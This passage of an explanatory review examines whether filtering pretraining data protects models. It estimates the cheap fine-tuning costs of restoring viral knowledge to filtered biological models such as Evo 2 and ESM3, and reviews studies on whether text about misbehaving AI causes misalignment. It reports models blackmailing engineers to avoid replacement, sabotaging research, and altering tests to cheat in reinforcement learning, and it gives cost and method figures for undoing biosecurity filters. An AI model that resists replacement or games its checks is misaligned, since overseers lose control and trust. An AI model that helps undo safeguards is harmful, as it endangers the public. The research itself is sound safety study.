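| 650 million | −0.068 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | $47 to $79 |

Retraining returned the averages to the unfiltered level, but on some individual sets of measurements the retrained models were still as much as 0.136 behind the unfiltered ones. Retraining also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, although at 650 million weights this loss was less than a tenth of the gap that retraining closed on viral proteins.

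These prices include computing but not the cost of finding and preparing the viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues' omission is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between runs may have affected the comparisons between sizes. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to do harm, and no one has worked out how to estimate the second from the first for models of this kind.

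### Do larger models hold out longer?

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising amount of retraining needed could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They also found that larger models needed more retraining as a share of pretraining, but Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical text out of the training data for small language models, found that their larger models needed a smaller share.

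The difference may come from how much pretraining data the teams used. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, as developers normally do. The teams could both be right if larger models need more retraining but their pretraining grows even faster, because the amount of retraining would then rise while its share of pretraining fell. The amount is a better guide to who can afford an attack, since that is what an attacker has to pay for. The share shows how much cheaper it is to restore the missing knowledge to somebody else's model than to train one from scratch.

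The protein results are also weaker evidence of growing resistance than they first appear. A model with 3 billion weights needs about 4.1 times as much computation per token as one with 650 million. Multiplying the smaller model's retraining cost of $14 to $15 by 4.1 gives roughly $55 to $62, which is within the range Maiwald and colleagues measured for the larger model. The larger model may therefore have needed more computation to process the viral data, but no more data. It learned more from each step of retraining but started further behind.

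If the amount of data stayed the same and the cost rose in proportion to model size, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost about $4,700 to $7,900. This estimate is rough because such a model is a hundred times larger than the largest in the study. That cost would deter a casual experimenter but probably not an organised group.

Studies agree more closely that filtering takes more away from larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that as language models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. But a model that loses more to filtering can still be easy to retrain on those subjects.

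### How a strong safeguard can be cheap to undo

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported 17 hours on two chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to be the total for four attacks. On that reading, one attack takes about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. If each attack took 17 hours, the cost would be about $170.

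The estimate assumes that the 10,000 training steps in that attack are enough to recover the lost knowledge. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model at that point, so the estimate is somewhat low for a full recovery. It also assumes that the attacker already has suitable documents and knows how to fine-tune a model.

When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the results, it quoted Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because the filtered models' scores rose during the attack.

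O'Brien and colleagues can still be right that filtering resists tampering more than ten times as well as earlier safeguards, which fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. If 10,000 steps cost $50, then 300 steps cost $1.50. Filtering can therefore raise an attacker's cost more than thirtyfold and still leave it at only $50.

An attacker can restore a filtered model with little training because they only have to add the missing subject. The model can already read, write and follow an argument, and its original training covered a great deal of science. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the original training.

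Filtering's advantage over other safeguards also depends on the comparison. Rathi and Radford tested their filters against RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to replace its internal processing of a subject with noise. At 1.8 billion weights, models trained with unwanted tokens removed needed 13 times as much retraining as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model, while models trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents and found a much larger advantage, but on a different subject and against a different method. Developers therefore can't count on a tenfold advantage.

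An attacker needs engineering skill as well as money. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the need for skill is a fragile barrier because AI companies are trying to build agents that can do AI research. Once an agent can handle the engineering, the main remaining protection is the cost of the attack.

A lack of data can be a much stronger barrier than a lack of computing power. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Luca Righetti, Kamile Lukosiute and James Black estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, could now cost as little as $50,000. The database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion to build. The effect of filtering should therefore last longest when the missing material is hard to obtain, unlike public virus sequences.

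### What happened to Evo 2 and ESM3

Developers have already relied on filtering in released biological models, such as Evo 2, the DNA model trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes. The developers of ESM3 went further for the open version of their protein model. They removed sequences found only in viruses and sequences from an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they stopped the model from following prompts about viruses and toxins. The filtering substantially reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change elsewhere.

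Researchers have since attacked Evo 2's filter several times. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the model on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores about 4, and lower is better.

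The model's median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the 110 viruses it had trained on, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 viruses it had not seen. A control model that the team fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between 3.55 and 3.73 could be due to chance. Much of the improvement on the 110 viruses may therefore be memorisation.

The team also tested whether the model could tell which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although none of its training had included that virus. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A specialised public tool scored 0.8, so anyone who wanted these predictions would get better ones from that tool.

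Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found a clearer recovery in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned Evo 2 for 28.9 hours on one H100, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour. Its average correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of an ESM-2 model whose training data included viruses. Wei and colleagues note that the correlation is still modest and that their results don't show a real-world threat.

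Fine-tuning Evo 2 has also become easier. In March 2026, Lukosiute spent a weekend trying to repeat the experiment by Black and colleagues with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Black, an expert, had needed several weeks, while Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology. The work cost about $760, and the agent never refused to help. Perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the viruses in the training set and from 3.60 to 3.09 on unseen ones, though the drop on unseen viruses was again not statistically significant.

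Righetti and colleagues caution that Lukosiute could use training code that another group had published in the meantime, and that the comparison had no control group working without an agent. They also think the retrained model poses little danger because other public models already outperform it.

None of these studies can show how much of the lost ability came back, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own unfiltered models for this reason. Their result is also the closest available evidence on ESM3, whose design derives from ESM-2, and it suggests that retraining would soon undo the effect of ESM3's filter.

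### Working it out from what remains

A filter removes documents that state a fact, but it may leave others that hint at it. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model can combine such hints. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), they fine-tuned models on examples that each gave too little information to identify a hidden concept. The models often identified it anyway and could use it in new tasks. For instance, a model that learns the distances from an unnamed city to many other cities, one at a time, may work out that the city is Paris. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the clues are in the model's weights, not in the prompt.

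Later work has found more inferences of this kind. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they are given later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then began to act in general as if it were living in the 19th century. Checking the bird names one by one would not have given a developer a reason to remove any of them.

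These results fall far short of showing that a filtered model could rediscover how to make a pathogen more transmissible. The models had already learned about Paris and the 19th century in pretraining, so they only had to identify which city or period the examples pointed to. A filtered model may lack the relevant concept. The clues also made up much of a small fine-tuning set, while in a pretraining corpus they would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences.

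Models are also poor at combining facts in some simple ways. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) cites a finding that a model struggles to connect two facts without writing out its reasoning when they appeared in different paragraphs of its training text. A laboratory method requires many such connections. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on plenty of other biology but scored at chance level on the cloze test, which is consistent with this finding. That is reassuring about models with 7 billion weights, but much larger models may be better at connecting facts.

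A biological model can infer more about what was left out when the remaining data is closely related to it. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and tested it on others. When they held out one species but trained on its close relatives in the same genus, the model learned to predict the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA after 0.72 chip-hours, which cost about $3. When they held out a whole genus, a thousand steps of training on the rest of one family reduced perplexity by only about 20%, and in another family 2,000 steps made no significant difference. A filter that removes one dangerous species but keeps its relatives therefore gives almost no protection against fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that when they removed only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families.

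A model can also gain some knowledge of viruses from data that isn't about them. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which no virus filter would remove. This closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of viral proteins that were not closely related to the fine-tuning data. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

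Wei and colleagues argue that Evo 2 had learned useful information about viruses despite its filter. They used a few thousand measured mutations to fit a simple formula to the model's internal activity, and the formula reached a correlation of 0.159 without any fine-tuning of the model. But Evo 2 did only 53% better than Llama 3.1, a language model not trained specifically on genetic sequences, which reached about 0.10 with the same method. A model with no special knowledge of genomes thus provided roughly two thirds of the signal, which suggests that much of the signal came from the measurements used to fit the formula.

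### Looking it up

Filtering gives almost no protection when a model can search and one easy-to-find document states the answer plainly. O'Brien and colleagues tested this case by putting abstracts in the prompt. They always supplied the right abstract, and they had designed the questions so that a non-expert with the abstract could answer them trivially.

Missing knowledge limits a model more when the answer is spread across many sources or nobody has written it down. The user may not know what to search for, and a model that wasn't trained on the subject is less able to suggest it. The model may also fail to notice that two papers describe the same problem in different terms, or that one of them is wrong. The test with abstracts did not measure any of these effects.

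The breadth of the filter probably matters too. Rathi and Radford's models had lost nearly all of medicine, not just one specialised topic, and they could produce medical words but almost never used them correctly. A model that has lost that much might struggle to use a medical paper even when given the text, but it would also be much less useful to a doctor.

Looking things up can also expose a user. Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model without the filtered knowledge would have to write out long reasoning about a dangerous task, which gives a monitoring classifier more to detect. This advantage applies only to closed models.

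Better agents weaken the remaining protection, because an agent can run hundreds of searches and read every result. Some protein models already retrieve related sequences while running, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may be less effective for them. An agent can also collect the material for further training. Black and colleagues deliberately withheld their set of virus genomes, but Lukosiute's agent assembled a similar one from public sources. The $47 to $79 estimate does not include that work.

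## Does reading about misbehaving AI make a model misbehave?

The filters described so far keep facts out of a model. Filters meant to improve its disposition would instead target descriptions of AI systems. Training text contains many descriptions in which an AI lies, seizes power or refuses to be switched off. Some come from science fiction, and some from research aimed at preventing that behaviour.

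In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alexander Turner (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that text about misbehaving AI could help cause the behavior it describes. Under this hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, a model that learns from essays warning that advanced AI will want the wrong things is more likely to want them itself. Turner says in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

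The proposed mechanism starts with how a base model predicts text. To do this well, the model has to predict how many kinds of people and characters behave, so it will continue a courtroom scene differently for the judge and for the defendant. Post-training then teaches it to respond as an AI assistant. If most of what it has learned about AI comes from stories in which machines turn on people, betrayal will be among the behaviors it predicts for an AI. Because it generates its responses from these predictions, it may betray people too.

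In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this expectation the alignment prior, the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character. Post-training changes the mix, but perhaps only for the kinds of situation it covers. If so, the model would fall back on the prior in unfamiliar situations.

Some evidence for this comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic report by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, but the difference suggests that safety training had attached good conduct partly to the character named Claude.

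Stories about misbehaving humans can also make a model misbehave. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser starts slipping in harmful suggestions after being insulted. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

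The same researchers found that the assistant picks up more habits from characters who resemble it. They trained a model on stories in which helpful characters often mentioned bees and dismissive characters often mentioned crows, and the assistant mostly picked up the habit of mentioning bees. A filter that removes text about AI would miss helpful human characters with a hidden flaw, and these may influence an assistant more than an obvious villain. But the experiment used fine-tuning, where 100 stories affect a model far more than they would among the billions of sentences in a pretraining corpus.

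### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in pretraining. They compared four models whose training data differed in its coverage of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. They reused the pretrained model from *Deep Ignorance* as the unfiltered one.

For the filtered model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents, and the researchers repeated some of the remaining text to fill the gap. Because the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, comparing the filtered and unfiltered models shows the effect of reading about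 AI in general, not only about bad AI.

The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus documents written by other language models. The team generated nearly 15 million of these documents, in the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film plots. One model got the half in which an AI in a high-stakes situation does the right thing, and the other got the half in which it does the wrong thing. In each case, the documents made up about 1% of the training text.

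To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 read writing about AI safety and turn it into 4,174 dilemmas with two options each. The bad option in each dilemma offers something useful for many different goals, such as resources or survival. In one dilemma, taken from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, the model is assigned to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the goals its developers specified, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own values but have it look faithful to evaluators.

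The dilemmas consist of 2,671 questions based on articles and 1,503 based on textbook material. For each article question, the team wrote roughly 2,800 good and 2,800 bad added documents. They wrote none for the textbook questions, to see whether any effect carried over. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
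| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of good AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that ignored the question would score 50%, because the researchers presented every dilemma with the options in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% is not far from having no preference, although an average can hide strong preferences on individual questions. Adding thousands of documents per question about badly behaved AI raised the score by only six points, to about chance, and had no effect on the textbook questions. This is weak evidence that reading about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave.

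The filtered model's results support the hypothesis better, since its rate of bad choices fell by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other. But the comparison rests on one training run per model. Each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or $80,000 at $4 an hour, and the team could not afford to repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

The good examples had by far the largest effect. They had an advantage on the article questions, though, because the documents described similar situations and the right choice in each. The 6% on the textbook questions shows that the effect extended to new dilemmas, but the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format. A model can learn which answer an AI is supposed to choose in such a quiz without behaving any differently when carrying out a task.

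### What was left after post-training

Commercial models go through post-training before release, so Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. They used 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of which concerned safety, and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also tested the models with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. With that prompt, the unfiltered model still made the bad choice on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with good examples.

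Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on bad examples made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered model, with or without the system prompt, but more than the model trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which gives post-training a clearer target, and they point to similar findings about toxic text. That can't be the only reason, because when they added the bad examples only near the end of base training, the harm lasted through post-training. They have no firm explanation for why the timing matters.

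Good examples worked nearly as well when they were added only late in training. After post-training, a model that had seen them throughout training made the bad choice 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen them only in the last 1% of base training, with a tenth as much added text. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

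The models trained on good examples lost some general ability. On seven standard tests, the unfiltered model averaged 49% and the filtered model 48%. Adding good examples throughout training lowered the average to 45%, and adding them late lowered it to 47%. Tice and colleagues call this loss minor. Losses on some individual tests were larger. The model with good examples throughout fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. The versions with late examples kept most of their science score but lost six points on MMLU, the general exam. There was only one run of each model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

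Good examples in pretraining also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave across many unrelated subjects.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a much more capable model. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI (around 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about bad AI, while the third skipped this stage.

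All three models then went through reasoning training, which used worked examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems with checkable answers. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the model trained on bad examples did worst, as the hypothesis predicts. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also chose well far more often than the 6.9-billion-weight models had.

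The pattern disappeared on seven chat tests that looked less like the documents. One used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that tend to draw out deception. Another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. The models with good and bad examples scored similarly on five of the tests. The model with good examples did better on the blackmail test, while the model with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no added documents on every chat test.

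In the agent tests, models could break rules secretly or cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Across the tests that were unlike the documents, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents a model had read.

Korbak and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the cases where bad examples helped. They suggest that documents about AI misbehaviour, however the story ends, might make the subject more salient, so the model learns good conduct faster during later training. They also warn that the documents may make a model better at noticing when it is being tested, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour.

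### Why the results differ

Both studies found the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but they disagree about how far the effect extends beyond those questions. Tice and colleagues had little evidence of this, because models with 6.9 billion weights are too weak for realistic agent tests. Their main results all come from two-option dilemmas, apart from a personality questionnaire.

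The difference in the amount of added text probably doesn't explain much. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of good examples, while Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion in their main model. But the late versions of their model got most of the benefit with only about 500 million.

The timing of the training data may matter more. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment judged the text by a written set of values. Models trained on these comments from the start of pretraining later made better choices in dilemmas about AI that their training had not covered. Models trained on the same comments only during midtraining showed no such improvement. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights and 19 in one with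 3 billion, which was also trained on five times as much text.

If that trend continues, OpenAI may have added its documents too late to affect behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But the trend is based on only two model sizes, and the comments were a different kind of text from Tice and colleagues' documents. The benefit also shrank when post-training did not use the character that had written the comments.

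The type of post-training may matter even more. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about clerks who minimise cost. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the models could not tell from the examples which motive was right.

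When the team presented cases where the two motives conflicted, a 110-billion-weight model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The documents had determined which motive the model followed when the fine-tuning left this open, as the hypothesis would predict. After the team changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, to favour the cheaper crew over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

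The two versions of the model were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both knew the charter's rules and claimed to prefer them to profit at roughly equal rates. The fine-tuning had changed what the model did but barely changed what it said about its values. Similarly, OpenAI found that the documents still affected answers to questions about AI conduct but had no consistent effect on conduct in the agent tests.

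Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a smaller model that answered without written reasoning, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% after training on worked examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues used a toy problem involving clerks and ran most versions only once. Still, long training on mathematics and code, which rewards correct answers and has nothing to do with values, could plausibly leave little of what a model picked up from stories.

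Anthropic, by contrast, has found that reading about well-behaved AI can make a model behave better. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. In a test where a model can avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer, this training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

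Anthropic's reinforcement learning trained for harmlessness, which its documents also encouraged, while the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's test had no safety content. Anthropic's documents also described the character the model would play and explained the reasons for that character's choices, while OpenAI used stories about assorted fictional AIs. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents like Anthropic's can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they were meant to behave.

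The most likely explanation is that text about AI gives a model a starting point, which later training can build on or erase. This text helps when post-training supports the same conduct but doesn't cover every situation. It does little when post-training is long and about something else, and a small amount of contrary training can reverse its effect. This explanation fits the results but is still a guess, because no experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time in a large model.

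Anthropic's results are weaker evidence about the harm done by bad examples. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reported the company's view that its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail mainly because of internet text portraying AI as evil. The technical report also attributes the behaviour to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and so did not prepare the model to act on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on expectations it had most likely picked up from science fiction. However, they never trained a model without the science fiction, and good stories could improve a model's behaviour even if science fiction had not caused the problem.

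### Adding good examples or deleting bad ones

Tice and colleagues' results favour adding good examples over filtering. Good examples cut bad choices by 36 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions, roughly twice the reduction from filtering, or more. Combining the two methods worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

The comparison was not quite even, because the team wrote the good examples with the article questions in mind but aimed the filter at AI in general. But adding text is also easier than filtering. A filter has to find and remove nearly a tenth of the corpus, including a lot of harmless writing about technology, while the examples take up 1% and the developer controls their content.

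Tice and colleagues think the good examples work partly because they include the bad option. In many of them, an AI considers doing something harmful, and the document explains why the AI decides against it. The filtered model was trained on very few documents about an AI facing such a choice.

Some researchers think this ignorance is itself dangerous. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to cheat, such as altering the tests that grade its code, and gets rewarded for it. Much of the writing that explains why developers object to this is about AI. A model that had never seen it might try cheating less often at first, but once it found a cheat that worked, it would have less reason to treat the cheat as wrong and might learn stranger lessons from the reward. It would also be less useful for AI safety research and for advising people about AI risks, since both require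 knowing how AI systems can fail.

The argument is plausible, and a few results fit it. The model trained on bad examples behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one, and in OpenAI's chat tests, training on either kind of document worked at least as well as training on neither. But Tice and colleagues' filtered base model, which had the least training data about AI misbehaviour, still made better choices than the unfiltered one. These results don't settle the matter, because the objection is about models that are rewarded for cheating, and neither team tested a filtered model under those conditions.

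Another approach keeps the bad examples but teaches the model how to interpret them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues, including researchers from both Tice's and Korbak's teams, invented a token and midtrained a model with 120 billion weights on documents about it. The documents said that AIs may misbehave in a research setting marked by the token and behave well everywhere else. The team then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice with the token in its system prompt, and tested it without the token. It misbehaved 17% of the time on tests unrelated to the advice, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents.

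The method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and prompts that resembled the ones used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. A simpler technique did as well or better without the documents. During fine-tuning, the system prompt plainly instructs the model to give harmful advice, and the instruction is removed afterwards.

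These follow-up studies all tested added text rather than removing discussion of AI from pretraining, so the fall from 45% to 31% has still been shown in only one pair of models. That comparison is the most direct test of Turner's original concern, and nobody has repeated it in a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

Even a confirmed effect might not last as AI becomes more capable. One commenter on Turner's post expected a superhuman system to rediscover deception for itself, whatever its developers had filtered out. More power helps a system pursue almost any goal, and it can work that out without reading fiction. Turner replied that the concern is that text saying AI deceives could make a model more likely to deceive, and that the aim was never to keep a model unaware of deception.

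The hypothesis has led some people to suggest that researchers should stop publishing warnings about AI, because the warnings could enter the training data and come true as a result. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project answers critics who made this complaint about its scenario. Turner doesn't support the suggestion either, and added a notice to the post that reads "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". Developers can choose what goes into a corpus, and Turner doubts that a few writers keeping quiet would make any difference among trillions of tokens.

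## Do models behave better or worse when harmful examples are removed?

Text about AI is only a small part of what developers might remove to improve a model's behavior. For years they have filtered out insults, slurs and threats, assuming that a model trained on abuse will produce it. Researchers call such text toxic, and many measure it with Perspective, a classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

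Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing harmful examples can backfire. They think a model trained on plenty of abusive text represents abuse more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress later.

### Training on 4chan

Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights on C4, a collection of web pages that contains little toxic text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion, raising its share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points while keeping the clean text at about 20 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

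Their explanation starts from a shortage of space. A language model has to represent more concepts than its internal states have dimensions. Researchers often picture each concept as a direction in the space of those states, and with too few dimensions some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues call the largest overlap between concept i and any other concept j its entanglement:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

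Each v is an arrow of length 1 pointing in a concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 when the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with that of something harmless, such as slang, and suppressing one would damage the other. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers gave the network more examples of it.

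To look for the same effect in the language models, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect toxic text. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were more accurate than probes on the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average. The next step relies on the best components, so it mattered more that the 25% model had a larger number of components that were very good at separating toxic text from the rest.

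That step is steering, in which a program shifts the activity of 30 chosen components away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Intervention | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
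|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without intervention, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model, but after steering it is much less toxic. Strong steering also damages the 4chan model more, so comparing the two at the same steering strength overstates its advantage. The advantage is still large when the damage is roughly equal. With medium steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2, while the clean model with strong steering has a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.8.

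Commercial developers shape behaviour mainly through further training, and the advantage of including 4chan text was less consistent after that training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, toxicity was 39.3 for the clean model and 37.5 for the least toxic model trained with 4chan text. After direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the corresponding scores were 38.9 and 26.9.

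Li and colleagues also tried an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

### A controlled dose

Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training text. At higher percentages it rose again but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan. Li and colleagues call a 25% share exaggerated and don't recommend it.

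Their result is therefore weak support for training on everything. They added a measured amount of toxic text to an otherwise clean corpus, probably more than an unfiltered corpus would have contained. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2 were toxic, compared with 0.6% of C4. The comparison is rough because some 4chan posts are harmless, but a developer who wanted to reach 10% would have to seek out toxic text.

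The best share of toxic data may also differ for a large model. In the experiment, 10% came to roughly 2 billion tokens. If 0.6% of a 10-trillion-token corpus were toxic, it would contain 60 billion tokens of toxic text. Even cleaned data gives current models more than enough toxic text if the amount determines how well they represent it, but may give them too little if the proportion does, as the toy network suggests. Li and colleagues didn't test larger models, and advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

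### What toxicity filters removed by mistake

Several years earlier, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion weights on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents with high Perspective scores. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. They gave each model harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic was 44% for the unfiltered model and 17% for the most heavily filtered one. Li and colleagues likewise found that, before steering, a base model trained on less abuse produced less of it.

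Checking the outputs worked better than filtering the training data. When Welbl and colleagues left the training data unchanged and used a separate classifier to choose among the model's continuations, the chance fell to 5%.

Detoxification also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. A filtered model had more trouble writing about these groups, even positively. Human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic overall, but they often disagreed with Perspective about outputs it still scored as highly toxic. A developer who kept lowering the score would partly be training the model to avoid text that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic.

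Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with methods that developers apply after pretraining. One method multiplied GPT-2's perplexity (lower is better) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. With another method, perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times the level for White-aligned English to almost 400 times at the highest setting.

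Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that developers use to build toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments, and classifiers learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

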